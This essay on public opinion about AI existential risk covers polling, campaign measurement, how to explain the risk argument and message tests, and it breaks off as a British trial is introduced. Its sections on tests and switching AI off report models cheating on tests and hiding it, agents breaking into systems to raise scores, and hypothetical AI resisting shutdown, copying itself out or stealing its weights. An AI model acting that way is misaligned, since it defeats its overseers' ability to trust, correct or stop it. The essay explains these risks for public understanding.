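The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one. Yet respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues describe this ranking as unprompted, but they also describe people placing AI alongside other issues, which is a kind of prompt. Respondents might have ranked AI even lower if they had been asked an open question.

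Their explanation is that most people see AI as one of several things making life more precarious, rather than as a separate problem, and that their concern about it shows up as worry about their jobs and children and distrust of the people in charge. A father who fears that AI will keep his daughter from finding a first job might tell a pollster that the biggest problem is unemployment. If this explanation is right, standard lists of problems understate how much AI matters to people.

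That may be true, or people may be worried about AI but more worried about other things. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 Americans in early 2025 and found that worry about AI had risen since 2023, but that a majority still worried only a little or not at all. Seismic had some reason to prefer the hopeful explanation, since it exists to raise public concern about AI and announced that the issue was "about to break into the mainstream".

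AI may have moved up the list since then. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. But this survey covered a different set of countries and asked about the future, which favours AI over problems that people already have. Measuring how much salience has grown would require asking the same question again in the same places.

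### Seismic's five groups

Seismic also tried to find the people most likely to act. The researchers showed respondents fifteen pairs of opposing statements and asked where they stood between them. They combined answers that tended to go together, then used statistical clustering to sort respondents into twenty groups. They picked five groups whose members were unusually inclined to take civic action and were either unusually worried about AI or thought their jobs were exposed to it.

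- *Tech-Positive Urbanites*, about 20 million people across the five countries, are highly educated, follow the news and protest more than most. They use AI a great deal and are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that it could soon do almost everything in their job.
- *Globalist Guardians*, whom the later paper calls World Guardians, number about 31 million. They tend to be richer, somewhat older and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They worry less about their own jobs than about future generations, and 60% think there is too little regulation.
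- *Anxious Alarmists*, *Diverse Dreamers* and *Stressed Strivers* make up the rest. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *One of the most comprehensive public opinion studies to date*, a summary of the report that ChatGPT wrote, describes the Alarmists as seeing AI as another symptom of a system in decline. The Dreamers are hopeful but care about children's safety and inclusion, and the Strivers are overwhelmed by daily life and vulnerable to losing their jobs. These sketches are rough. The summary calls the Alarmists "disengaged" and then describes every group as more politically active than average.

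The groups are useful for deciding whom to talk to first, but they don't show that anyone in them would respond to a campaign. The researchers chose the groups partly because their members said they were politically active, so their political activity is not a finding. Sorting 10,000 people into twenty groups also leaves an average of about 500 in each, or 100 per country, which is too few to say much about a single group in one country, such as Stressed Strivers in Poland.

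Different questions also produce different groups. *UK Compass* divides Britons into six "mindsets" based on their concern, excitement, trust and views about who will gain from AI. In the two mindsets most likely to switch parties, 96% and 94% want stronger laws. A campaign trying to influence British MPs might find these groups more useful than Seismic's.

### What a campaign can count

A campaign can succeed or fail at six different things, and success at one doesn't imply success at the next.

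| Outcome | A reasonable measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many different people saw the message, and for how long | Whether they took anything in |
| Understanding | Whether they can explain the argument in their own words some weeks later | Whether they believe it |
| Concern | How worried they say they are about one particular risk, in the same words each time | Whether they care about it more than the rent |
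| Salience | What they name when asked, without a list, for the country's most important problem | Whether they will do anything |
| Action | Letters, donations, votes and hours of volunteering, counted where possible | Whether anyone in power noticed |
| Policy | The duties in the law that passed, and whether anyone enforces them | Whether it would have passed anyway |

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts had enormous reach, but reach is only the first row. The rows also don't have to occur in order. The people who protested against a New Jersey data centre in July took action without needing to understand the argument about superintelligence, and Engagious' respondents supported policies without sharing the concern behind them. A group should therefore decide which row it is trying to change before it starts, or it will be tempted to report whichever number went up.

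### Why a rise after a campaign proves little

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden jump in the share of Britons who chose AI when asked which threats to human survival they took most seriously, a question YouGov had been asking for six years. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in spring 2023, so advocates could easily claim credit for these changes.

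But ChatGPT had come out only two weeks before Pew's December survey, and millions of people tried it over the following months. News coverage of AI multiplied, and much of it had nothing to do with extinction. The warnings may have contributed a lot to the rise or almost nothing. A national poll can't separate their effect from that of ChatGPT and the other news coverage, because the whole country was exposed to all of them.

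To measure its effect better, a campaign needs a comparison group of similar people it didn't reach. Suppose, for illustration, that a group picks twenty towns, chooses ten of them at random and runs advertisements only there. Concern rises from 40% to 46% in those ten towns and from 40% to 45% in the other ten. The best estimate is that the campaign added one point and that the other five came from something affecting all twenty towns. Choosing at random matters because campaigners otherwise tend to pick the places where they expect to do well.

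In a repeated panel, researchers interview the same people before and after a campaign. This shows who changed their mind and removes much of the noise from comparing two separate samples, which can differ just because the second happened to contain more worried people. A panel still needs a comparison group, because other news can also change people's views. People also drop out, and those who stay may start paying more attention to AI because someone keeps asking them about it. Polling an audience before and after a talk has the same weaknesses, and the audience also chose to come, knows what the speaker is hoping for and answers within the hour.

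Asking about a risk the campaign never mentioned also helps. If worry about deepfakes rises as much as worry about loss of control after people watch a video about loss of control, something other than the video's argument probably caused both increases.

Search data is cheap, arrives daily and records what people do outside surveys, but it is easy to misread. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the extinction statement in May 2023 and barely moved during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. A smaller peak in August 2025 was a by-product of far greater interest in the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers found this when they added searches for "AI suicide". Without that comparison, an advocate might have taken the peak for renewed interest in extinction risk.

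Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until that same month, which Trippenbach and colleagues take as evidence that earlier safety events had failed to interest the public in regulation. This evidence is suggestive, but Google Trends reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so one very large peak can make everything else look flat. Searches also show curiosity, which could come as easily from a sceptic as from someone who has been persuaded.

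### How many people a survey needs

Suppose 40% of the public is worried about losing control of AI, and a campaign raises that to 43%. In the United States, that would be several million more worried adults, and most campaigners would be delighted. To detect the increase, a group has to distinguish it from chance differences between survey samples.

The usual standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. The 5% level means that if opinion hadn't changed at all, the group would wrongly report a change one time in twenty. Power of 80% means that if the 3-point rise is real, the group will find it four times in five. For two separate random samples, the number of people needed in each is:

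(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.57) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,200

The first bracket contains the standard values for the 5% significance level and 80% power, the second measures how much individual answers vary, and the last figure is the size of the change. That figure is squared, so halving the change quadruples the sample needed. The group needs about 8,400 interviews across the two waves.

Real polls need more respondents, because pollsters give some people's answers extra weight to make the sample resemble the population, and this makes the results less precise. The loss of precision can be calculated from published margins of error. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) has a margin of 2.8 points for 1,690 people, where a simple random sample of that size would have 2.4. With the same loss, the group would need about 5,800 people in each wave instead of 4,200.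 *UK Compass*, which deliberately interviewed extra people from some groups, has a margin of 2.7 points for 2,774 people, making it about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,300. With that loss, the number needed in each wave rises to nearly 9,000.

Most campaign polls are much smaller than this. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 Americans about AI that June, which is a typical sample size. Two polls of that size would detect a real 3-point rise only about three times in ten, even before any loss of precision from weighting. They could reliably detect only a rise of about 6 points or more. If a group runs two such polls and finds "no significant change", that is only weak evidence that its campaign failed.

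King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported that the share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. The later survey had 2,055 respondents, and the earlier one was probably Deltapoll's, which had 1,090. If both are treated as simple random samples, the rise is 4 points, give or take 3.7, which is just statistically significant. If weighting widens the margin of error as much as it did in Verasight's poll, the rise just misses significance. It may well be real, since the share seeing more benefits also fell by 4 points, but the evidence is too weak to base a strategy on.

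A change in opinion is much harder to detect when a campaign reaches only part of the country. If one adult in ten sees a video and it raises concern by 3 points among those who see it, the national figure rises by 0.3 points. Detecting that would take about 420,000 people in each wave, so even a careful national poll is nearly useless for judging most campaigns.

There are cheaper ways to learn something:

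- Show the video to a randomly chosen half of a survey sample and something unrelated to the other half, so that nobody's effect gets diluted. This still takes about 4,200 people in each half for a 3-point effect, and people whom a researcher pays to watch will pay more attention than people scrolling on a phone.
- Interview the same people twice. If their two answers are fairly closely related (a correlation of 0.6, say), about 1,700 people are enough to detect a 3-point rise, though not to show what caused it.
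- Measure something that the campaign should change by a lot. If 10% of people can explain the argument without the video and 20% can after watching it, about 200 people in each group will show the difference.

For a small group whose aim is public understanding, I would start with the last of these, since it is affordable and measures that understanding.

### September 2026 as a test

September 2026 was probably the biggest burst of publicity the risk has ever had. Coxon resigned on the 8th, the heads of the leading companies called for slower progress on the 12th, and Trump hosted the signing of the White House accord on the 29th. If warnings from insiders change public opinion, the effect should be visible in this period.

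Several earlier polls provide a baseline. In July, Verasight found that 61% of Americans felt anxious about the rise of AI, while 48% were excited about its possibilities (people could agree with both). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same core questions to 1,330 American adults in February and March and to 1,320 in June and July.

The first poll after Coxon's posts came within a fortnight, when The Economist and YouGov surveyed Americans on 18–21 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans should worry advocates who hope to keep the issue out of party politics. The AP-NORC poll in which 64% answered "too fast" followed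 in October.

Verasight's 61% and AP-NORC's 64% don't show a 3-point rise, because one poll measured anxiety and the other measured the belief that AI is developing too fast. The 64% may not reflect a change, since 65% of Britons had said the same nine months earlier. YouGov's finding is better evidence that something changed. But Quinnipiac had already recorded an 11-point rise in the year to March, so concern may have been growing well before anyone resigned.

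Even a sharp jump in mid-September wouldn't show what caused it, because Coxon's posts, the reactions to them and the chief executives' statements all came within five days. This is a serious problem for a donor deciding whether to pay for the next whistleblower's publicity or the next chief executive's essay, though not for someone who only wants to know the public mood.

Annenberg can best say more, because its two earlier waves show how fast opinion was already moving. If it asks the same questions again, it can compare any change since July with the change between winter and summer. But with about 1,300 people in each wave, it would probably miss any shift smaller than 5 or 6 points between two waves.

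Anthropic (2026) has the opposite problem. It surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 as the first wave of a planned series, and a second wave of that size could detect a change of less than 1 percentage point. But so much happened between the end of 2025 and September 2026 that it would be hard to tell which event caused the change. Anthropic is also a party to the debate, so outsiders will want to see its questions.

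Nobody could have scheduled a survey around Coxon's resignation, but advocates expect more moments like it. One of the larger groups could ask a standing panel of a few thousand people the same few questions every month, so that it would have responses from just before the next such event. It could also ask afterwards who had heard the news, and compare how much their views changed with how much everyone else's did. People who follow AI news differ from people who don't, so the comparison would be imperfect, but far better than anything available for September.

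## Explaining the argument to someone who has never heard it

The argument for existential risk from AI has only a few steps, and most adults could follow them. But people usually picture AI in a way that makes the conclusion sound absurd. Someone who thinks of a chatbot when she hears "AI could kill everyone" will reasonably stop listening. It therefore helps to explain first what AI companies are trying to build and how they build it, and to bring up extinction only once the listener can see where the danger would come from.

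In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, and why. About 31% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those people said other problems mattered more, 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, 22% said it wasn't a threat yet and 9% said people would control it. Only 3% mentioned science fiction, so someone explaining the argument will probably need to answer these other objections more often than comparisons to killer robots.

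### What the companies say they are building

One of those respondents wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages." The argument is about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, so someone can accept it and still see no reason to fear Siri. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't worried about any current system either.

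Such an AI would resemble a large organisation whose staff are all brilliant, work day and night, think much faster than people and can copy themselves in minutes. It could run a research programme, or plan against an opponent who was trying to stop it. Even people who accept the earlier part of the argument often imagine a better chatbot that still waits for questions.

Companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, so that part is easy to show. Whether they will succeed, and when, is less certain. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the profits would be enormous, that AI can speed up AI research, and that no law of physics limits intelligence to brains. Those are good reasons to think superintelligence is possible, but weaker reasons to think it is close. The best reply to someone who thinks it is still far off is that learning to control such a system may take longer than building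 it. Trippenbach and colleagues list people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth as a barrier to understanding, so it may also help to remind people what AI couldn't do three years ago.

### Why training is different from programming

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how AI systems learn to write. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a new analysis of their data, reports that 39% correctly said the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules. When asked what a chatbot does as it answers, 45% thought it looked up the answer in a database. Regular users were just as likely to think so.

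This mistake undermines the rest of the argument. If programmers wrote the rules, then AI "will only do as programed", as another of Rethink Priorities' respondents put it, and somebody can find and patch the fault behind any bad behaviour.

A language model starts as billions of numbers with more or less random values. Developers feed it text with the next word hidden, and it guesses the word. A program compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely next time. After trillions of words, the model can write fluently. Developers then give it tasks and strengthen whatever led to high scores, which turns the text predictor into an agent that can write software or do business online.

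Nobody can read the numbers inside a trained AI the way a programmer reads code. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

Developers do influence how a model behaves, though it is easy to go too far here and suggest that they don't. They choose the training data and the rewards, they can retrain a model that misbehaves, and researchers are getting better at interpreting the numbers. But there is no faulty line of code to delete, and it is hard to tell whether retraining removed a bad tendency or taught the model to hide it. It is also a mistake to say only that the model "just predicts the next word", although the survey counted roughly that as the right answer, because a listener may conclude that such a system could never make a plan.

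### Why good behaviour in tests doesn't prove good goals

In this argument, a goal is whatever a system's behaviour reliably steers towards. The word needs explaining too, because many people think that only something with feelings can have a goal. A chess engine feels nothing, yet it defends its queen and sets traps as if it wanted to win.

Suppose one AI system has learned to be honest, and another has learned to give whatever answer earns a high score. As long as testers can recognise and reward honest answers, both systems behave the same way. They differ only when nobody can check the answer, or when the second system finds an opportunity the testers never thought of.

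There is growing evidence that this problem is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can tell a test from real use, and models that cheat on tests and learn to hide their plans to cheat. The story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to raise their test scores is a good example for newcomers because it needs no technical background.

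Good behaviour is still some evidence of good goals, but experts disagree about how much. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution selected humans for surviving and reproducing but produced creatures that crave ice cream, and they expect AI training to miss its target in a similar way. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer supervising it and pausing it to run clever tests and make changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there is still not enough evidence to tell whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control.

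### Why would it want to harm us?

AI could kill people without hating them, just as a builder who drains a marsh to put up houses has nothing against the frogs. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." Many people instead picture a robot that hates humanity. One respondent told Rethink Priorities that AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over, since it doesn't "experience actual emotion".

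This answer shows that a system could be deadly without malice, but it doesn't show that training will produce indifference. Companies train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so a future system might care about people at least a little. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that it is overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. They add that the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty. Many researchers who take extinction seriously are far less confident, and a newcomer should hear that.

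### Why not just switch it off?

People can switch off today's AI systems, and it is best to say so straight away. The worry is about a system capable enough to anticipate being switched off. Whatever its goal, the system can't achieve it after someone has turned the system off. Noah Wilson, who has written short explainers and tried them on the public, uses the example of an AI designing a nuclear power station. It would try to prevent a shutdown so that it could finish the design, even though it had no wish to live.

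*Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that such a system would have good reason to behave well until it had copied itself to computers its owners didn't control. It also argues that companies hate turning off a source of revenue, and that they found reasons to dismiss each incident in which they saw models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up the model).

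There may also be no obvious moment to act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a route to losing control in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. It also notes that people might release highly independent systems on purpose. A government could physically turn off its country's electricity, but none would do it as a precaution. If hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on AI as they do on electricity, it would still be possible to turn the AI off, but nobody would dare to.

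Informed people probably disagree about this step more than any other. Kraus argues that intelligence isn't the same as power. Better security could stop a model from stealing its own weights, cheaper models could watch it for signs of scheming, and billions of other AI agents might oppose it. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) includes a similar idea, that there will be checkpoints where people can intervene, among three common arguments against worrying about extinction. A lot depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can learn from small failures and use today's systems to help make the next ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sharp break separates systems that are safe to study from systems that could kill everyone, but Kraus finds that they never make clear why.

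Another answer to "why not switch it off?" is to agree that it's a good idea and explain what it would require. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians on openparliament.ca, a witness argued that governments still have to build an off-switch, by which he meant the "technical, institutional and legal capability" to restrict AI development if they decided to.

### Why competitors don't slow down

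A listener may ask why a company would build something that might kill its own staff. Each company can believe that it is more careful than its rivals, and that stopping would only let a less careful one build it first. Governments reason about other governments in the same way. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described this pressure from inside the companies, and a listener can understand it without knowing anything about computers.

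However, an explanation that ends with an unstoppable race is both wrong and depressing. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a moratorium is in a country's own interest if losing control would be bad enough compared with the other stakes. A government that expected the winner of the race to die along with everyone else would have no reason to want to win. The model can't show that governments will come to see losing control as that bad, but it suggests that explaining the danger changes the incentives.

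### Isn't this science fiction, or marketing?

The best answer to the first question is that films are poor evidence either way. A listener who wants to know whether serious people study the risk can look at who took part in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. This shows that serious people study the risk, but not that disaster is likely. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights the report's caution that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observes that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk.

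Advocates sometimes make this objection stronger than it needs to be. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a long story about Sable, an AI that starts a pandemic and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus finds parts of the story implausible, especially that the developers do no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI.

A related objection is that people always panic about new technology. In conversations, Wilson got the impression that some friends and relatives softened when he replied that no law of nature guarantees humanity's survival and that the world reduced the danger from nuclear weapons partly because so many people were afraid of them.

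If a listener suspects the argument is marketing, it is fair to concede that a company can benefit from seeming to have something immensely powerful. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the year before OpenAI existed, and Bengio is an academic with no chatbot to sell. The argument also doesn't depend on trusting any company, since a listener who thinks the executives are liars can still ask whether they know how to control what they are building. This reply works less well against the suspicion that executives exaggerate how close they are to building something that powerful, which may sometimes be true.

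### What analogies explain, and where they mislead

Comparing AI to a new species is a good way to explain the danger of sharing a planet with something more capable. Humans have driven many animals to extinction without hating them, mostly by being better at getting what they wanted. But the comparison leaves out the advantages that AI developers have. Developers design AI systems, choose what to reward in them and test them before release, and the animals could do none of this with humans.

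A chess engine shows how something can pursue an aim without feelings. It also shows that you can predict who will win without predicting a single move, so you can explain the risk without knowing exactly how a superintelligence would defeat people. The comparison is flawed because chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. In the real world, an AI might need months of experiments to develop a new weapon, and people could notice. A person who is losing at chess can also close the laptop, so a sceptical listener may think the analogy shows that people could defeat a dangerous AI by switching it off.

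Nuclear weapons are a useful example of how rival countries can agree to limit something dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares also use nuclear reactors to explain how a self-sustaining process can escalate faster than its operators can respond. But unlike a bomb, AI can make plans and help people with everyday tasks such as homework. Kraus adds that nuclear weapons were developed from explosives that were already lethal, whereas a dangerous AI would follow chat assistants that have so far been mostly harmless.

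The comparison can also start an argument about which danger is worse. Many of those who disagreed with the extinction statement objected to its mention of pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Some might have supported action on AI if nobody had asked them to rate it alongside other disasters. So nuclear weapons are probably better as an example of how countries can cooperate than as a measure of how bad AI is.

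### Whether explanations change people's minds

The earliest tests were encouraging. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, showed news articles and videos about AI risk to 500 American and Dutch adults, 50 for each survey. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. *AI x-risk in the news*, the Observatory's April 2023 follow-up, tested seven items on 350 Americans, and all seven raised people's estimates. After seeing an item from The Economist, 52% of its audience moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction or added it, compared with about 30% for two Fox News items. The researchers suggest that people learn more from outlets they trust, which is plausible. But the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Its users lean liberal,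 so Fox's own viewers might have reacted differently.

Neither test had a comparison group, and some participants probably guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggests that asking an audience whether a talk was convincing may be an unreliable way to judge it. AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each participant estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one short argument and estimated again. Ten of the eleven arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which includes the case that people will build highly capable agents with the wrong goals. The eleventh was a dummy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants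 rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked lower on how much it raised their estimates, but still above two of the real arguments.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate while only 7 raised it. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. The poll was small and informal, and nobody randomly assigned people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed. Explainers still shouldn't hide the other side, because people will hear it eventually and a campaign for public understanding fails if its audience knows only half the debate. Following each counterargument with a reply might work better, as one reader of the results suggested, but AI Impacts didn't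 test that.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, even though advocates use it constantly. It gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so many of them may have found the experts reassuring.

Wilson's pilot study had the opposite problem, with results that look too good. He gave 100 people one of four three-minute explainers, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. But he asked only afterwards how the reading had affected them, which encourages polite answers, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and family. A story about gradually losing control scored highest and a lesson on AI taking its goals too literally scored lowest, but the differences among the four weren't statistically significant.

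### The Harvard event

In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

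That 20-point jump makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median is the midpoint of the range the middle person picked. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably pushed the estimates up both times.

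Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. You would expect this pattern if the event taught people something new, but also if newcomers are more willing to defer to a confident speaker.

The study had no control group, and the sample was far from typical. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them agreed with the extinction statement before Soares spoke. The analysis includes only about half of the roughly 180 attendees. Soares also co-wrote the paper, though the surveys were anonymous. The result suggests that an hour of argument that includes real objections can shift the views of an interested audience, but a campaigner can't infer from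 it how people in a shopping centre would respond.

### Humanlike language and personal stories

Explainers often worry about saying that an AI "thinks" or "wants". Critics argue that such anthropomorphic language (which attributes human qualities to machines) makes people overestimate AI. But people already talk this way. In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, Americans and Indians who had no vocabulary for what chatbots do fell back on words like "thinking" and "reading".

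Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. They randomly assigned American participants to read one of two versions of seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version, for example, said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including blame for harm, loss of control and AI's effect on society. The evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other. The study had 815 participants and covered a single sitting, so it could have missed small effects, which might build up over years. Still, an explainer who says that a chess engine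 "wants" to win, and then explains what that means, probably isn't doing much harm.

Another 97 of the 815 participants read a "doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as much less positive, and they had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, which is disappointing for advocates because they most need people to grasp that idea. The results on control and testing are hard to interpret because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. The change in views about society is more reliable because participants answered the same question both times.

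*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) took a more personal approach. Participants told an AI system about their lives and then spent six or seven minutes writing a story with it about how an event would affect them. One comparison group read a ready-made story on the same topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The two experiments were about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites (894 people), not AI risk.

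Writing a personal story made both problems feel closer than the ready-made story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and these effects are fairly modest.) Attitudes to policy changed less consistently, by 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, where the difference from unrelated writing wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think people may be easier to persuade on subjects where they haven't made up their minds, which would help advocates if it holds for loss of control.

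Some participants rejected the science story because its 14-month wait for a doctor seemed too long, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others thought so hard about their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. A personalised story about superintelligence could easily have both problems. It might work better to start with an ordinary situation, such as a manager who finds that nobody at her company can overrule the AI any more, and then explain why that could happen everywhere.

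### How long the effects last

Nobody knows whether these effects last. The Harvard attendees answered their second survey the same evening, and the other studies also measured their effects within a single session. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it didn't check whether its own did.

### A sample explanation

This version takes about a minute to say aloud:

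> Several companies are trying to build AI that is better than any person at almost all intellectual work, including strategy and science. Engineers train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well, instead of writing the rules it follows. They can't yet read those numbers to find out what goals it has learned. It may behave well in tests because its goals are good, or because it has learned what testers reward. If its goals are wrong, it could be dangerous without hating us. It has a reason to stop us from switching it off, because it couldn't reach its goals after that, and it may be better at planning than we are. A company that pauses to solve this risks losing to one that doesn't. Experts disagree about how likely a disaster is, but some of the most respected think AI could kill everyone.

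- *"Better than any person"* replaces the picture of today's chatbot, and "strategy" prepares the listener for the idea that AI could outmanoeuvre people.
- *"Nobody writes the rules"* corrects the belief that programmers did. "Can't yet" leaves room for progress in reading the numbers.
- *"Because its goals are good, or because"* admits that training might work. The claim is that a test can't tell the two cases apart, and a sceptic can accept that much.
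- *"Doesn't have to hate us"* gets rid of the angry robot before the listener brings it up.
- *"Once we have switched it off"* answers the most obvious question. "May be better at planning" is deliberately cautious, because experts disagree about whether such a system would win.
- *"Risks losing"* describes pressure on companies without claiming that nobody could ever stop the race.
- *"Experts disagree"* comes last and has no percentage attached. By this point the listener has an argument to judge, and doesn't have to take the experts' word for it.

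## Choosing whether to open with extinction or with present harms

A campaign that wants signatures, letters or votes soon should probably open with a present harm, one that AI is already causing or is about to cause. In two large tests of people's reactions to different arguments about AI, one American and one British, extinction came last. But neither test can show whether people who join because of jobs or electricity bills later come to understand the danger of losing control of AI. That question matters a great deal to a campaign for public understanding or for an international halt.

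### Eighteen messages, best and worst

On 20 and 21 October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling.

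Researchers call this best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. It forces people to choose, which helps because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give nearly everything a high mark. In this test each message came up about 3,540 times. Suppose, as an invented example, that respondents picked one message as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times. Its score would be:

(1,100 − 700) ÷ 3,540 ≈ +0.11

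If everyone chose at random, each message would be best about 885 times and worst about 885 times, and would score zero.

A score of +0.11 could also come from a divisive message, with 1,900 "best" choices and 1,500 "worst" ones. A group looking for a few thousand committed volunteers might well prefer that message to the blander one with the same score. The scores are also purely relative. Every "best" comes with a "worst", so the 18 scores add up to roughly zero, and some message has to come last even if all of them are persuasive.

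Jobs had the highest average score and the children's messages also did very well, with little difference between the three. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk did worst. The claim in the paper's abstract that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is a little too strong, because it came last or second to last in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

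The researchers tested only three messages per theme. One of the mental health messages, a short story about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. The other two averaged about zero. One badly written message about extinction could have had a similar effect, although the researchers found that theme generally mattered more than style.

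The messages were also short and of similar length, which probably put extinction at a disadvantage. Everyone knows what it means to lose a job, but it takes about a minute to explain why AI might kill people, and a listener who hears only the conclusion has little reason to believe it. So Seismic's test is good evidence that extinction makes a poor slogan, but much weaker evidence about how people would respond to a proper explanation. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study by Noah Wilson in which 80% of readers said his explainers had made them more supportive of regulation. That figure, like his others, is surely too high, but a message can rank last and still persuade people.

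### A trial of eleven arguments

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in early 2026. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. The trial tested 11 arguments on subjects including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by superintelligent AI.

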